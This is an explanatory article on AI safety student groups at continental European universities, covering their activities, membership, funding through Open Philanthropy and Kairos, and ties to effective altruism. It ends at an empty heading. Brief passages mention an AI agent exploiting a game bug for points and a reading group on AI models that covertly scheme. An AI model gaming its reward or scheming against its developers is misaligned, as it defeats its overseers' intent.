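# AI safety student groups at continental European universities

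## What the groups are and where they exist

AI safety student groups are volunteer associations at universities whose members learn about and discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and in some cases prepare for a career in reducing them. The continental European groups are young. Students at Delft University of Technology started theirs around the end of 2022, and doctoral students at the University of Amsterdam followed in September 2023. A handful of organisers do most of the work, and the groups for which figures exist have between twenty and sixty active members.

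AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Scholars who met in Australia in May 2025 chose a somewhat narrower working definition, the effort to understand and mitigate severe risks from advanced systems, especially those that act with considerable autonomy from human oversight (MINT Lab, *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus*). Technical researchers try to make AI systems do what their builders intend, and test whether they do. Others work on governance, the groups' usual term for policy work on laws, standards and agreements between states. People in both areas pay close attention to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

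Jan Wehner, one of the Delft organisers, explained the technical worry in a spring 2023 interview for *Humans of TU Delft* in Delta, the university's newspaper. If a programmer rewards an AI agent for a high score in a video game, hoping that it will learn to play well, the agent may instead find and exploit a bug that yields points. Wehner worried that the same gap between the stated and the intended goal could be catastrophic in a system far more effective at reaching its goals. He also said that he saw "huge positive potential" in AI, and that realising it meant looking at the risks first.

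### A normal semester

Organisers usually open the semester by recruiting for an introductory course, a programme of several weeks with set readings and a weekly discussion. Many of them call it a "fellowship". Participants take it in a cohort, a small group of usually 4 to 10 people, under a facilitator, who leads the discussion and is as a rule a volunteer who took the course earlier. Many groups borrow their readings from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety online and publishes its curricula. Its older course names, AGI Safety Fundamentals and AI Safety Fundamentals, survive on many groups' pages. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.)

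The students in Zurich advertised the course with an evening event in the main building of ETH, the federal technical university. They spent an hour and a half on current problems in the field, what researchers do about them and how worried one should be, and then presented a six-week programme. The event page, *AI Safety Intro Evening*, lists 53 people as having attended.

Other activities are for people who already know the basics. The Delft organisers held weekly "deep dives" into a single topic, and hackathons, which are short competitions where teams build something on a set theme. At one hackathon, teams designed tests for whether an AI system is safe to deploy, then tried to build them. AI Safety Amsterdam's *About us* lists talks by researchers, a weekly café lunch, help with master's theses, and a small team of master's students who work on mechanistic interpretability, the study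 of what computations go on inside a neural network. Students in Lausanne once ran a simpler event on a Tuesday evening, advertised as Safe AI Lausanne's *The Burrito Reading Group*. They picked a paper and read it together at seven, then ate and argued about it at eight.

Participants range from bachelor's students to working professionals, and the mix varies from place to place. Of the five Delft organisers in 2023, three were master's students and two were bachelor's students. Doctoral students founded the Amsterdam group, and one of its current directors has a background in marketing and behavioural science. The Zurich group recommends machine learning experience and a completed introductory course for its *Paper Reading Group*, while the Aachen and Stockholm groups invite anyone who is curious.

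### Zurich, Delft, Amsterdam and Munich

The volunteers who run AISafety.com keep a directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, last updated on 30 March 2026. It labels each group "very active", "active", "semi-active" or "inactive". The entries give no reason or date for these labels, so they are only a rough guide to how active a group is, and they predate the autumn semester of 2026.

The directory labels **Zurich AI Safety** "very active" and describes it as a group of students, researchers and professionals at ETH Zurich who run courses, seminars and research projects. Its event pages give no founding date or membership figure, so the headcounts listed for events are the nearest measure of its size. The page for a reading group on a paper about AI models that scheme, or covertly pursue aims their developers did not give them, lists 23 people; Alex Lloyd, a co-author, came to present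 the paper. The page for a meeting on how language models can pass behavioural traits to one another through seemingly unrelated data lists 12. These figures probably count registrations, because the page for a session still open for registration shows "4 Going" where the past events show "23 Went" and "12 Went". Actual attendance may therefore have been lower. Zurich also has PEAKS, a coworking space for people in AI safety or effective altruism, the movement whose members try to find and do what helps others most. Few cities on the continent have a similar space.

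The **Delft AI Safety Initiative** was about four months old when Delta interviewed Wehner. By then its five organisers had held two hackathons and were running their introductory course, which ended in a small project, for the second time. Wehner thought that "roughly 20 to 30 people" took an active part. This is an organiser's early estimate, and the spring of 2023 was an unusually good time to recruit. Delta's editors noted beside the interview that more than 1,800 people, some of them Delft academics, had just signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of AI systems for at least six months. Three years later AISafety.com still listed the group as active. The group's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum describes programmes, hackathons and events for students and academics, much as Wehner had, but its calendar was empty. That is weak evidence that the group was inactive,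 because groups often announce their events elsewhere and the Delft students had used WhatsApp for this from the start.

The **AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam**, now called AI Safety Amsterdam, began among researchers. Stoop (2024), in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, interviewed the co-founder Leonard Bereska, a doctoral student in AI, for the university magazine Folia. Bereska said that rapid progress in language models and public warnings from researchers had given him and several other doctoral students a "wake-up call". They organised lectures and panel discussions, and asked lecturers one by one to include AI safety in their courses. Bereska was surprised by how readily the lecturers agreed. Within a year the group had grown from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students. Stoop does not say who counted towards the 60,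 so the figure does not show that Amsterdam had two or three times as many committed people as Delft. Bereska had counted on researchers and was surprised that the strongest concern came from students.

The leadership has since changed. The three directors are now Andreea Ioana Chivu, Julia Belloni, who is taking a master's degree in AI, and Ana Paula Castillo, while Bereska supervises the interpretability team. Patrik Bartak, who used to help coordinate the Delft group and led reading groups and courses there, is an adviser. AI Safety Amsterdam has advertised two courses on BlueDot's curriculum, one technical and one on governance, with its own facilitators. The organisers also offer to match students with research supervisors from universities and industry, but the group listed only one research output, an interpretability project still in progress. AISafety.com rated the group "active"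 in March 2026.

**Munich AI Alignment** differs from the other three groups. Its organisers listed it on the Effective Altruism Forum as a city group, without the "university" tag that the Delft group has, and described it as a hub for research, coworking and reading. AISafety.com listed it as "inactive" in March 2026. That label may be out of date, but nothing in the group's own entry contradicts it, as the entry gives no events, founding date or membership figure. A student in Munich looking for others interested in AI safety would have had better luck with Safe AI Germany, a national initiative that AISafety.com rated "very active", or with a group in another city.

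### Stockholm and Copenhagen

Neither capital appears to have an active student group like those in Delft or Amsterdam. Stockholm does have a citywide group, Stockholm AI Safety, which holds an event every other Wednesday evening and welcomes researchers, developers, policymakers and people who are "simply curious". Events include reading groups, lectures, debates and socials. The organisers aim to discuss AI "in a Swedish context", and one workshop covered Europe's plans for AI. Students can join, and may get more from meeting professionals than from a campus club. But no university hosts the group, and its programme doesn't follow the academic year.

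The nearest student group is AI Safety Gothenburg, on the other side of Sweden. AISafety.com describes it as a student group at Chalmers University of Technology and rates it "active". Its organisers listed it as both a university group and a city group, and say it serves the Gothenburg community through courses and joint projects.

Denmark's oldest AI safety meeting place is AI Safety Danmark, an online discussion group for people anywhere in the country, with a Facebook page and a regular reading group. The hosts of the *AISafety.com Reading Group*, who direct readers to that Facebook page, describe their sessions on the Effective Altruism Forum. After small talk and introductions, the host summarises a paper for about 20 minutes, the group discusses it, and everyone decides on the next one. The summaries go up on YouTube.

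Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, whose main campus is in Odense, run a regular academic reading series on AI safety. The AI Safety & Interpretability Lab's *AI Safety Readings* lists meetings through February and March 2026, mostly on Monday afternoons, each with a named presenter and a recent paper. The lab welcomes people of any background. At the University of Copenhagen, the scheduled event closest to the subject was CPAI's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety*, a sceptical 2026 meeting with funding from the Carlsberg Foundation. It invited scholars to "characterise, map, and critique" AI safety as a field, and the science writer Adam Becker was among the keynote speakers. Danish organisers also announced a free national conference on AI safety for late August 2026, with room for 60 people.

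### Other groups on the continent

Groups with similar names can differ a good deal in what keeps them going. Student clubs run semester by semester and have to replace their organisers as they graduate. City groups draw on residents who stay for years. A research lab's reading group lasts as long as the researcher who leads it stays in the post and remains interested.

The AI Safety Initiative Groningen offers workshops, talks, hackathons and an introductory course, and runs a research hub. Its organisers have published a statement on its website about their decision to take money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The Tilburg AI Safety Initiative concentrates on governance, while most of the other groups lean towards the technical side. Safe AI Lausanne brings together students from the technical university EPFL and the University of Lausanne, and is formally a working group of the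 city's effective altruism chapter. In March 2026 it started a fortnightly *AI Safety Reading Group*. Students, mostly from the technical university RWTH, lead AI Safety Aachen, whose events are free and open to everyone. The group's page on the event site Meetup had 47 members.

Berlin has a city network that holds talks and meetups about once a month, and occasionally a hackathon, conference or retreat. The Budapest AI Safety Group offers courses, hackathons and free one-to-one mentoring to both students and professionals. In Bonn, the mAI alignment lab started a reading group on 19 February 2025. Florian Mai had founded the lab at the University of Bonn that January.

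AISafety.com's labels for these groups on 30 March 2026 were as follows. Its entry for Budapest goes by the name AI Safety Hungary.

| City or country | Group | Kind | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | Zurich AI Safety | Students, researchers and professionals at ETH | Very active |
| Delft | Delft AI Safety Initiative | Student group | Active |
| Amsterdam | AI Safety Amsterdam | University group of students and researchers | Active |
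| Munich | Munich AI Alignment | City hub | Inactive |
| Stockholm | Stockholm AI Safety | City group | Very active |
| Gothenburg | AI Safety Gothenburg | Student group, also open to the city | Active |
| Denmark | AI Safety Danmark | National discussion group, largely online | Active |
| Groningen | AI Safety Initiative Groningen | University group, also for the city | Very active |
| Tilburg | Tilburg AI Safety Initiative | Student group | Active |
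| Lausanne | Safe AI Lausanne | Student group within an effective altruism chapter | Active |
| Aachen | AI Safety Aachen | Student group | Very active |
| Berlin | AI Safety Berlin | City network | Very active |
| Budapest | AI Safety Hungary | Students and professionals | Very active |

### How many groups there are

*AI safety university organizing*, written by group organisers who compared notes in 2024, reports that the number of such groups worldwide had grown from nearly zero to about 70 "within the last few years". Many had grown out of effective altruism chapters and were becoming more independent of them. In an older comment on *aisafety.community*, an early catalogue of AI safety communities, a reader reported a private list of about 40 university groups, most of which had no public presence online. Any count may therefore miss groups, and a place with no known group may still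 have one, since a small club without a web page in Copenhagen or Stockholm, for example, could easily go unnoticed.

More recent figures measure other things. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, which introduced the map that now accompanies the AISafety.com directory, mentions over 100 in-person communities, including city groups and coworking spaces as well as student clubs. Kairos, the nonprofit that gives student groups money and mentoring through its Pathfinder programme, reported 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries for autumn 2025. The fellows are individual organisers, so one group can have several, and the figures leave out groups outside the programme. In a July 2026 count for the United States, Chin and Rodskog (2026), *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities. They were launching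 an effort to start more, beginning with American campuses, but Chin told a reader who asked about other countries that they would accept leads from anywhere and were moving towards working globally.

At least fifteen of the directory's March 2026 entries for continental Europe name a university as the home of the group or its members and have a label better than "inactive". Six are Dutch (Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Nijmegen, Tilburg and Utrecht), three are German (Aachen, Saarland and Tübingen) and two are Swiss. The others are in Gothenburg, Bergen, Barcelona and Trieste. The Netherlands also has a national network that links people to courses and meetups, in collaboration with the European Network for AI Safety. The Netherlands has twice as many of these groups as Germany but about a fifth of the population, so a country's size evidently matters less than whether somebody has started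 a group nearby.

### The organisers' poll

The same organisers who counted 70 groups also asked one another what works, in three steps. In June 2024 thirteen current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online. Over the next two months the conveners asked organisers at eleven universities for a retrospective of about two pages on how their group worked, and received seven. They wanted each group to write alone first, so that a confident early opinion would not sway the others. From the seven documents they drew up 21 claims about running a group, and in August around 15 organisers voted for or against each claim at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run such groups. Voters could also mark a claim for discussion, whether or not they agreed with it, and the participants then discussed eight of them. Organisers from thirteen groups took part in at least one of the steps.

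The result records what experienced organisers believed in the summer of 2024, including which habits they agreed on and which they disputed. It cannot show that a habit works, because nobody compared groups that had it with groups that did not. Where *AI safety university organizing* gives figures for both sides, the votes on a claim total between 7 and 12.5 (some voters split their vote), which is fewer than "15 organisers" suggests. Two people changing their minds could therefore reverse several of the results. The written summary also sometimes leans the opposite way from the vote. For example, it lists hands-on content in introductory courses as beneficial, tagged "uncertain", although the claim that such courses should have it lost by 2.5 to 7.

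A further difficulty is that the conveners sought out organisers from what they called the world's top groups, and an organiser whose group had folded was unlikely to be at the workshop. A group like the one in Munich might have taught them as much as a thriving one. The advice also leans towards American universities. For example, according to the list, some groups require participants in their introductory courses to be "at least juniors", meaning in the third year of a four-year degree or beyond. The next workshop in the series took place in Berkeley, according to *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*. The vote table gives only totals, with no breakdown by group or country, so it can't show whether organisers at continental universities would have voted differently. The organisers thought that the culture of a campus or country changes what works there, and they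 asked readers to treat the whole list as "rough early guesses".

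## Founding a group: organisers, money and the link to effective altruism

Few students decide to start a group. Chin and Rodskog, who founded groups at two American universities before they began looking for other founders, say that a founder has to speak in public and become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. They add that the early months take a lot of time, and that the students who would do it best are often busy with other ambitious plans. They think many capable students shy away from these demands, don't know what help is available, or have never thought of starting a group. They call this a bet, based on their experience as organisers.

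### Who organises

Doctoral students, like those who began the Amsterdam group, have some advantages as founders because they see lecturers daily as colleagues and can expect to stay for several years. The Amsterdam founders needed that standing because, as Bereska told Stoop, competition in AI research on their campus was high and sometimes hindered collaboration. He also said that open academic debate about "science fiction-like" AI systems had been unheard of at the university a year earlier.

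Founders can come from outside computer science. AI Safety Initiative Groningen lists sixteen team members, six with a background in law. Law students lead the group's governance programme and facilitate its discussions, and two doctoral students look after research and training. Few groups begin with so many people, but a technical founder could divide the work the same way by asking a law student to take on policy from the start.

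Funders have not asked for much experience either. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for most of this work until 2025, told applicants that earlier organising experience could help but was generally not the main factor. Kairos, which has since taken over, wants founders who have a strong interest in AI safety and can explain the main concerns to a beginner. Organisers who shared their experiences in 2024 agreed that handing a group over to successors is a significant challenge, so it helps to have a co-founder who will graduate later.

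### Legal form

A few students can meet to read papers without any legal form, but they may need one to book rooms as a university association, open a bank account or accept a grant. They can then found an association, set up a foundation or join an existing association.

Forming an association is easy in Switzerland. The University of Zurich's *Recognition process* advises students to check first whether one with the same purpose exists. If none does, they need at least two members, the minimum under Swiss law, and must agree on a purpose and statutes, for which the university supplies a model. To be officially recognised, the association must also meet the university's criteria, but it can exist without recognition.

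EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, is stricter about who runs an association. The president and at least half of the committee must be students there or at the University of Lausanne. The association's statutes must require more than one signature before it can commit money. Its purpose must fit EPFL's mission or student life. The association may have no political or religious affiliation, although it may take part in debates on issues related to study. A course on AI policy should be acceptable under these rules, but a formal tie to a campaign organisation would be harder to defend.

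The founders of Safe AI Lausanne worked inside an existing association, Effective Altruism Lausanne. They described their group as "recently created" when they advertised its *Panel*, held in early December 2023 with speakers from the canton's government and EPFL. The following March they held a round table, *AI Horizons*, with two EPFL professors, one of them the president of the Swiss Science Council. The event page lists 72 people. Effective Altruism Lausanne's standing on campus probably helped the new group, but the group members' own contacts may have mattered just as much.

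In the Netherlands, an organisation that wants to be a legal entity can set up a *stichting* (foundation). PauseAI, a campaign organisation rather than a student group, did so in February 2024 and received Dutch charity status the same day, which lets its donors deduct their gifts from tax. This helps an organisation that relies on donations, but matters little to a student club that mainly needs money for food. The Amsterdam student group took a simpler route, and the University of Amsterdam lists it on its computer science pages, alongside academic seminars, as an affiliated initiative. Affiliation gives a group a recognisable name and a place among researchers, but does not by itself create a body that can hold money.

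Funders care about that difference. On its form for experienced organisers, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, Kairos requires applicants to state whether their group has its own legal entity, and warns that being an official university club "does not count". It defines a legal entity as something for which a person has filed paperwork with the government, which fits an American nonprofit or a Dutch foundation well. A Swiss association with two members and statutes is harder to place, because it is more than a campus club but may never have filed anything with the state. Its founders can tick "I'm not sure" and explain.

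### From Open Philanthropy to Kairos

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local effective altruism groups, ran an early funding programme for university groups. Open Philanthropy then started its University Organizer Fellowship, which made grants from 2022 onwards. Asya Bergal said at the launch that Open Philanthropy would fund a much wider set of groups than the Centre had, including groups for AI safety, forecasting and rationality.

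Open Philanthropy paid organisers for their time and covered their group's expenses. Undergraduates working part-time typically received the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain, and the foundation set rates for other countries by the local cost of living. Group budgets commonly ran from $2,000 to $40,000 a year. Group leaders could also request pay for colleagues who worked less than ten hours a week. The money usually went as a lump sum to an individual, who was neither an employee nor a contractor. Open Philanthropy did not pay founders for work they had done before applying.

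Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* gives a total of about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024 and lists more than a hundred places where the foundation supported groups. They include Delft, ETH Zurich, EPFL, Aachen, Bonn, Stockholm, Uppsala, Lund and Gothenburg's Chalmers. The Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam is listed, but the University of Amsterdam and all Danish universities are absent. The list is a poor guide to who funded which AI safety group, because it also covers effective altruism groups, is not exhaustive and usually gives only the university. The only AI safety group on the continent that it names is Groningen's.

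On 22 July 2025 Kairos took over the support of most AI safety groups, as it announced in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, and Open Philanthropy closed its own programme the same day. Open Philanthropy had already passed funding for effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism and wanted to move its small grants elsewhere where it could, but it had found no clear candidate for the AI safety groups before Kairos. It explained that it still valued the groups but thought organisers had benefited from more active support than it could offer.

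Student founders now apply to different funders depending on the kind of group they run. Pathfinder is only for groups that work on AI safety or AI policy, and Kairos refers effective altruism groups back to the Centre, so a student who runs both kinds has to apply to both funders. It is unclear from the published terms where a group like Safe AI Lausanne should apply, because it works on AI safety but belongs to an effective altruism chapter.

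### What Pathfinder offers

A group in the Pathfinder Fellowship first gets $500. Its organisers then draw up a budget with their mentors' help, and Kairos uses it to provide longer-term funding for meals, rooms, publicity and similar costs. When it took over, Kairos promised groups about as much funding as they would have received from Open Philanthropy, and said its bar for admission would be broadly similar.

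Pay for organisers did change, and only "select" graduate students can now get a stipend. A bachelor's student who would have earned an hourly rate under Open Philanthropy now works unpaid. In American usage "graduate student" includes master's students, and if Kairos applies it that way in Europe, three of the five Delft organisers of 2023 would have been eligible to ask. They might still have fallen short on hours, because Kairos asks on the support grant form how many graduate organisers will spend at least 15 hours a week on the group, not counting research, which is a lot on top of a master's degree. When Kairos announced the programme, it had not settled how to pay the stipends, and mentioned that its partner might hire the students as contractors or employees. European students may want to ask how that works abroad before counting on the money.

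The partner, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), is an American nonprofit that acts as fiscal sponsor, which means it holds money for groups that have no legal entity of their own. Organisers pay the group's bills with a card that has a spending limit. No grant goes into a student's bank account, which Kairos expects will simplify organisers' taxes and make the spending easier to track. Groups that have their own legal entity receive grants instead. For most new student groups in Europe, fiscal sponsorship removes the main practical reason to set up a foundation.

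An effective altruism association in the group's own country has sometimes done a similar job. Open Philanthropy gave $21,092 through Effective Altruism Geneva to Lausanne AI Alignment, a student group at EPFL, for a ten-day bootcamp on machine learning and alignment. Effective Altruism Sweden has offered fiscal sponsorship and acted as the formal employer of people who had their own grants. In the United States, the MIT student club MAIA (not to be confused with the Munich group) has a parent nonprofit that also supports its sister club at Harvard.

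Mentoring, the other half of Pathfinder, comes from Kairos' earlier Fieldbuilder Support Program, which paired organisers of AI safety groups with experienced ones. According to Kairos, that programme had split off from the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Pathfinder site, *Pathfinder Fellowship*, says that Kairos asked mentors in the first round to hold three weekly one-hour calls and then to talk with their fellow every month or two. Mentors typically have at least a year's experience of running a university group. Fellows also get workshops, a shared Slack workspace and a library of articles on running a group. The site quotes an organiser at the University of Turin who found the advice "great", but Kairos chose the testimonials, so they are unlikely to include complaints.

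When advertising the Pathfinder Fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum, Topaz confirmed that anyone leading or planning to found a university AI safety group can apply, wherever they live. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) lists the same offer for autumn 2026, with a deadline of 28 July. Kairos set the same deadline for mentors in *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder (Fall '26)!* (2026), which describes the fellowship as lasting a semester.

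These dates suit American universities better than German ones, where winter semester lectures usually start in October. A student in Munich or Aachen who wants to begin that autumn has to apply more than two months ahead, during exams or the holidays. Pathfinder Support Grants, which provide money without mentoring, are open all year but are little help to newcomers, because Kairos intends them for organisers who have already been through a programme of this kind. It may refer newcomers to the fellowship instead. The grants can also take more than two months to process. For spring 2026, Kairos promised that applications received by 23 November would be processed by 2 February.

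Kairos (2026) announced in September 2026 that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, and that Kairos had $50 million in new funding for two years across all its programmes. The money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which used to pay student organisers directly and now funds their groups through Kairos. One commenter on the announcement feared that Kairos was expanding in too many new directions at once. This matters to student groups because, if Kairos ran into trouble, there would be no obvious second funder for AI safety groups of this kind.

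### How Groningen explains its money

Taking a grant from Open Philanthropy can raise questions at a university because the foundation has been close to the companies whose products the groups discuss. The organisers of AI Safety Initiative Groningen answer those questions on their website. They say they got the grant after a written application and an online interview, and that it covers activities such as reading groups, career workshops, talks and retreats. Their only obligation was to send a report of at least two paragraphs within 30 days of the end of the grant. They conclude that none of the grant's conditions compromises their independence.

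The organisers also list reasons why a reader might worry. Open Philanthropy's main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy once made a grant to OpenAI and received a seat on its board as a result. Holden Karnofsky, its chief executive for most of its history, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and holds equity in both companies. The organisers also report the criticism that the foundation uses its wealth to focus policy and research on future harms rather than present ones. They think these ties have "potentially benign explanations which we are currently most convinced by", and they invite anyone who disagrees to write to them.

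The statement omits the size of the grant, and the organisers are judging a funder whose money they took. Still, a critic could check nearly everything in it. The idea that a grant without conditions leaves a group free is weaker. The organisers acknowledge that catastrophic risk is a priority for them and that Open Philanthropy is "inclined to support us" for that reason. A funder can shape a field by choosing which groups to fund, without asking any of them to change. A group that wanted to focus on discrimination by today's algorithms, for example, would have been free to do so but might never have got the grant.

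The Groningen group's description also dates from the earlier arrangement. Organisers who join Pathfinder today agree a budget with a mentor and, unless they have a legal entity, spend through another organisation's card. These are ordinary controls for a funder. A group that wanted to follow its example now would need to describe these controls and explain who funds Kairos.

### Seeding new groups

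Kairos also funds the search for founders, in partnership with the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Chin and Rodskog launched in the summer of 2026. They argue that Pathfinder helps founders who apply, but Kairos has lacked the staff to look for promising founders who haven't. The initiative aims to find such students through referrals, persuade them to start a group, and support them until they can join Pathfinder. Chin and Rodskog are considering giving strategic advice and taking on some of the early organising work, either themselves or through volunteers from other groups.

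All 36 of their priority universities are American. They started with the US because they had limited capacity, knew American campus culture and thought American groups would have the most influence. They accept leads from other countries too, but promised only to connect people there "to the right people or resources". A student in Copenhagen can therefore ask them for an introduction, but has no reason to expect them to make contact first.

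A European founder currently gets much the same money and mentoring as an American one but has to take the first step alone, which Chin and Rodskog regard as the hardest part. This may change, as Kairos is recruiting staff to work with organisers worldwide and to start groups at new universities. It also wants to pay regional organisers to look after several groups each, and plans residences where organisers can learn from other groups. None of these plans has a European timetable.

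### Ties to effective altruism chapters

The local effective altruism chapter is often the obvious place to look for help with that first step, because some of its members are likely to have read about AI risk already. In Bonn, members of the chapter started a separate group, AI Safety Bonn. EA Bonn announced it as "an AI Safety spin-off" that would read and discuss papers roughly every two weeks, and left the details for a first meeting in the university's law building. Starting this way takes little work, since the organisers already have a mailing list and people who know one another. Students in Bonn can also join a reading group run by a research lab, the mAI alignment lab.

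Safe AI Lausanne has its own name, website and Telegram channel, but remains part of the EA Lausanne chapter. The chapter also runs AI safety events under its own name, such as the *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon*, which it held in an EPFL classroom.

Zurich's AI safety and effective altruism communities are separate but mix a good deal. Zurich AI Safety and Effective Altruism Switzerland have both hosted evenings in a series called AI Futures, and the PEAKS coworking space serves both communities. The University of Zurich's list of recognised associations, *Student Organizations*, includes Effective Altruism Zurich but not Zurich AI Safety, perhaps only because the AI safety group is based at ETH.

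Elsewhere the connection to effective altruism is looser. The AI safety groups in Delft and Munich appear in the Effective Altruism Forum's directory of groups, and Effective Altruism Netherlands has hosted an office where AI safety researchers also worked. A listing doesn't commit a group to anything, but it makes the connection public, and a student who looks up the Delft AI Safety Initiative may well find it first on an effective altruism website.

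Amsterdam comes closest to full separation from effective altruism. Neither Stoop's account of the group's founding nor the group's description, AI Safety Amsterdam, mentions the movement. AI Safety Aachen calls itself an "independent student initiative" but doesn't specify what it is independent of. These omissions are weak evidence of separation, since neither group has announced that it keeps a distance from effective altruism, and some members may also belong to effective altruism groups. Aachen's university also appears on Open Philanthropy's list of places with funded groups, so a group there could have a different name and different people from the effective altruism chapter but still have had the same funder.

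### The dispute over keeping a distance

Organisers disagree about how close AI safety groups should be to effective altruism groups. Those who favour distance worry that a visible link, such as a shared table at the club fair, may harm an AI safety group's reputation. Effective altruism's own reputation suffered when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors.

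They also worry that merging the groups would drive people away from both. A computer science student who is curious about AI safety may stay away because the group looks like a branch of a movement with views on charity, diet and careers. Likewise, someone who comes to effective altruism to learn about global health may leave if every social turns into a conversation about AI.

The case for keeping AI safety groups close to effective altruism groups is mainly practical. The same few students often organise both, and separating them doubles the number of meetings. Organisers who favour cooperation also argue that it motivates members, since those who want to do as much good as they can have a reason to keep working on AI safety after the novelty has worn off.

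In the 2024 poll of experienced organisers, voters opposed regularly co-hosting socials or coworking sessions with the university's effective altruism club by 9 votes to 3.5, though three people changing sides would have reversed the result. Their reluctance was specific to effective altruism. They backed collaboration with a campus AI ethics club by 8 votes to 0.5, and all of them favoured working with a campus AI club. The written summary lists the broader claim that AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from effective altruism as "uncertain". Some participants proposed a compromise in which the two groups hold occasional joint events but otherwise develop independently.

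None of the organisers had measured how many students a visible link puts off, or how many a shared organiser brings in. How separate the groups should be probably depends on their size. At a university where each group has dozens of active members, separate socials are easy to run and avoid the risk of putting students off. In a city where the two groups have four or five organisers between them, insisting on separation may force one group to close. The compromise suits that situation best, provided that the AI safety group has its own name, website and introductory course, so that a newcomer can join without first forming an opinion of effective altruism.

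AI safety groups and effective altruism chapters now apply to different organisations for funding, but this has done less to separate them in substance. A sceptical student who looks into who funds Pathfinder will soon find Coefficient Giving, and from there the history of effective altruism. Holding separate socials will not answer that student's questions, but a public statement like Groningen's at least gives them a position to argue with.

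## Recruiting students where no frontier lab is nearby

Most continental groups recruit in cities where no frontier lab does research. Their organisers can't count on a local lab researcher to give a talk, and their students rarely meet anyone who works on AI safety full-time. That is changing in a few places because Anthropic and OpenAI have been opening offices across Europe.

### Which cities have a lab

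Anthropic had seven European offices by 17 September 2026, when it announced the one in Madrid. Infobae's *Anthropic abre en Madrid su primera oficina en España* (2026) lists the others as London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich, Munich and Milan, so Anthropic had none in the Netherlands, Sweden or Denmark.

Zurich is the clearest exception. Anthropic confirmed in February 2025 that it was opening an office there, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025, updated 25 November 2026). By the update, about 20 people said on LinkedIn that they worked on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and half of them had joined in the previous six months. The update also cites a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic had rented space for about 150 desks in a former post office, to be ready in the first half of 2027. Neil Houlsby, who heads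 the office, has said his team helps develop Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). An ETH student can therefore meet people who build a frontier model without leaving the city.

It is less clear what Anthropic's staff in Munich and Paris do. Both offices existed by May 2026, when the company's head of international business said they would get "a lot bigger" (CNA's *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office*). He said the new Milan office was for sales, marketing and technical support, with some policy staff. If Munich is similar, a student there might find a speaker on regulation more easily than a research mentor.

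OpenAI already had offices in Paris, London and Dublin when it announced one in Stockholm in June 2026 (Dagens ETC's *OpenAI öppnar kontor i Stockholm*, 2026). It planned to open the office, its first in the Nordic countries, in the second half of the year. Its first recruit in Sweden, a former start-up founder, joined the applied engineering team to work with Nordic start-ups (Dagens PS's *Ungt stjärnskott blir OpenAI:s första rekrytering i Stockholm*). The first job adverts were for salespeople, technical advisers and specialists who help companies start using AI, and Omni's *Expert om kontorsplanerna* relayed the conclusion that Stockholm would largely be a sales office. In August OpenAI also announced plans for an office in Berlin (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*).

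Meta opened an AI research lab in Paris in 2015, and Google's AI researchers have worked in Zurich, Paris and Amsterdam. OpenAI announced offices in Zurich and Munich in the winter of 2024–25. The premise that no frontier lab is nearby is therefore false for Zurich and Paris, and doubtful for Munich. It holds best for Copenhagen and for smaller university cities such as Delft, Groningen and Aachen. A lab will soon have an office in Stockholm, but probably few researchers there.

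### What a nearby lab gives a group

Researchers at a nearby lab can speak at an evening event without a flight or a hotel, and are more likely to come back. They might advise on a student project or explain what a safety team does all day, which is hard to learn from papers. Students who meet them also see that the jobs exist and what sort of people get them. A group doesn't need a formal partnership for any of this, but the lab's local office does have to employ researchers.

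The Boston groups are a useful comparison because their contact with labs is documented. AISST, the AI safety group at Harvard, held joint workshops with MAIA, its counterpart at MIT, where members and participants in the introductory courses discussed AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and met researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, a course page from 2024, doesn't specify where the workshops were held or who paid for travel.

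All three organisations have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, thousands of kilometres from Boston, but the Boston students still met their researchers. The students' other advantages included an office in Harvard Square, experienced members who could lead discussions, and more than a hundred applicants a semester for the Harvard course alone. A researcher looking for future colleagues has much more reason to fly to Harvard and MIT than to Tilburg. Being little known may be a bigger handicap for a continental group than distance.

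Nobody appears to have compared groups near a lab with similar groups elsewhere, so it isn't known how much a lab helps. AISafety.com's activity labels show no clear pattern. In March 2026 it listed Zurich as "very active", but also Groningen, Aachen and Budapest, which have no Anthropic office, and it listed Munich, which has one, as "inactive". Even a larger sample would be hard to interpret, because labs tend to open where researchers already are. *Anthropic baut Zürcher Standort laut Bericht deutlich aus* (Conzett, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's Zurich office praised the city as an ideal place for AI research. Such a city would probably have an active student group even without a lab.

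### What groups use instead

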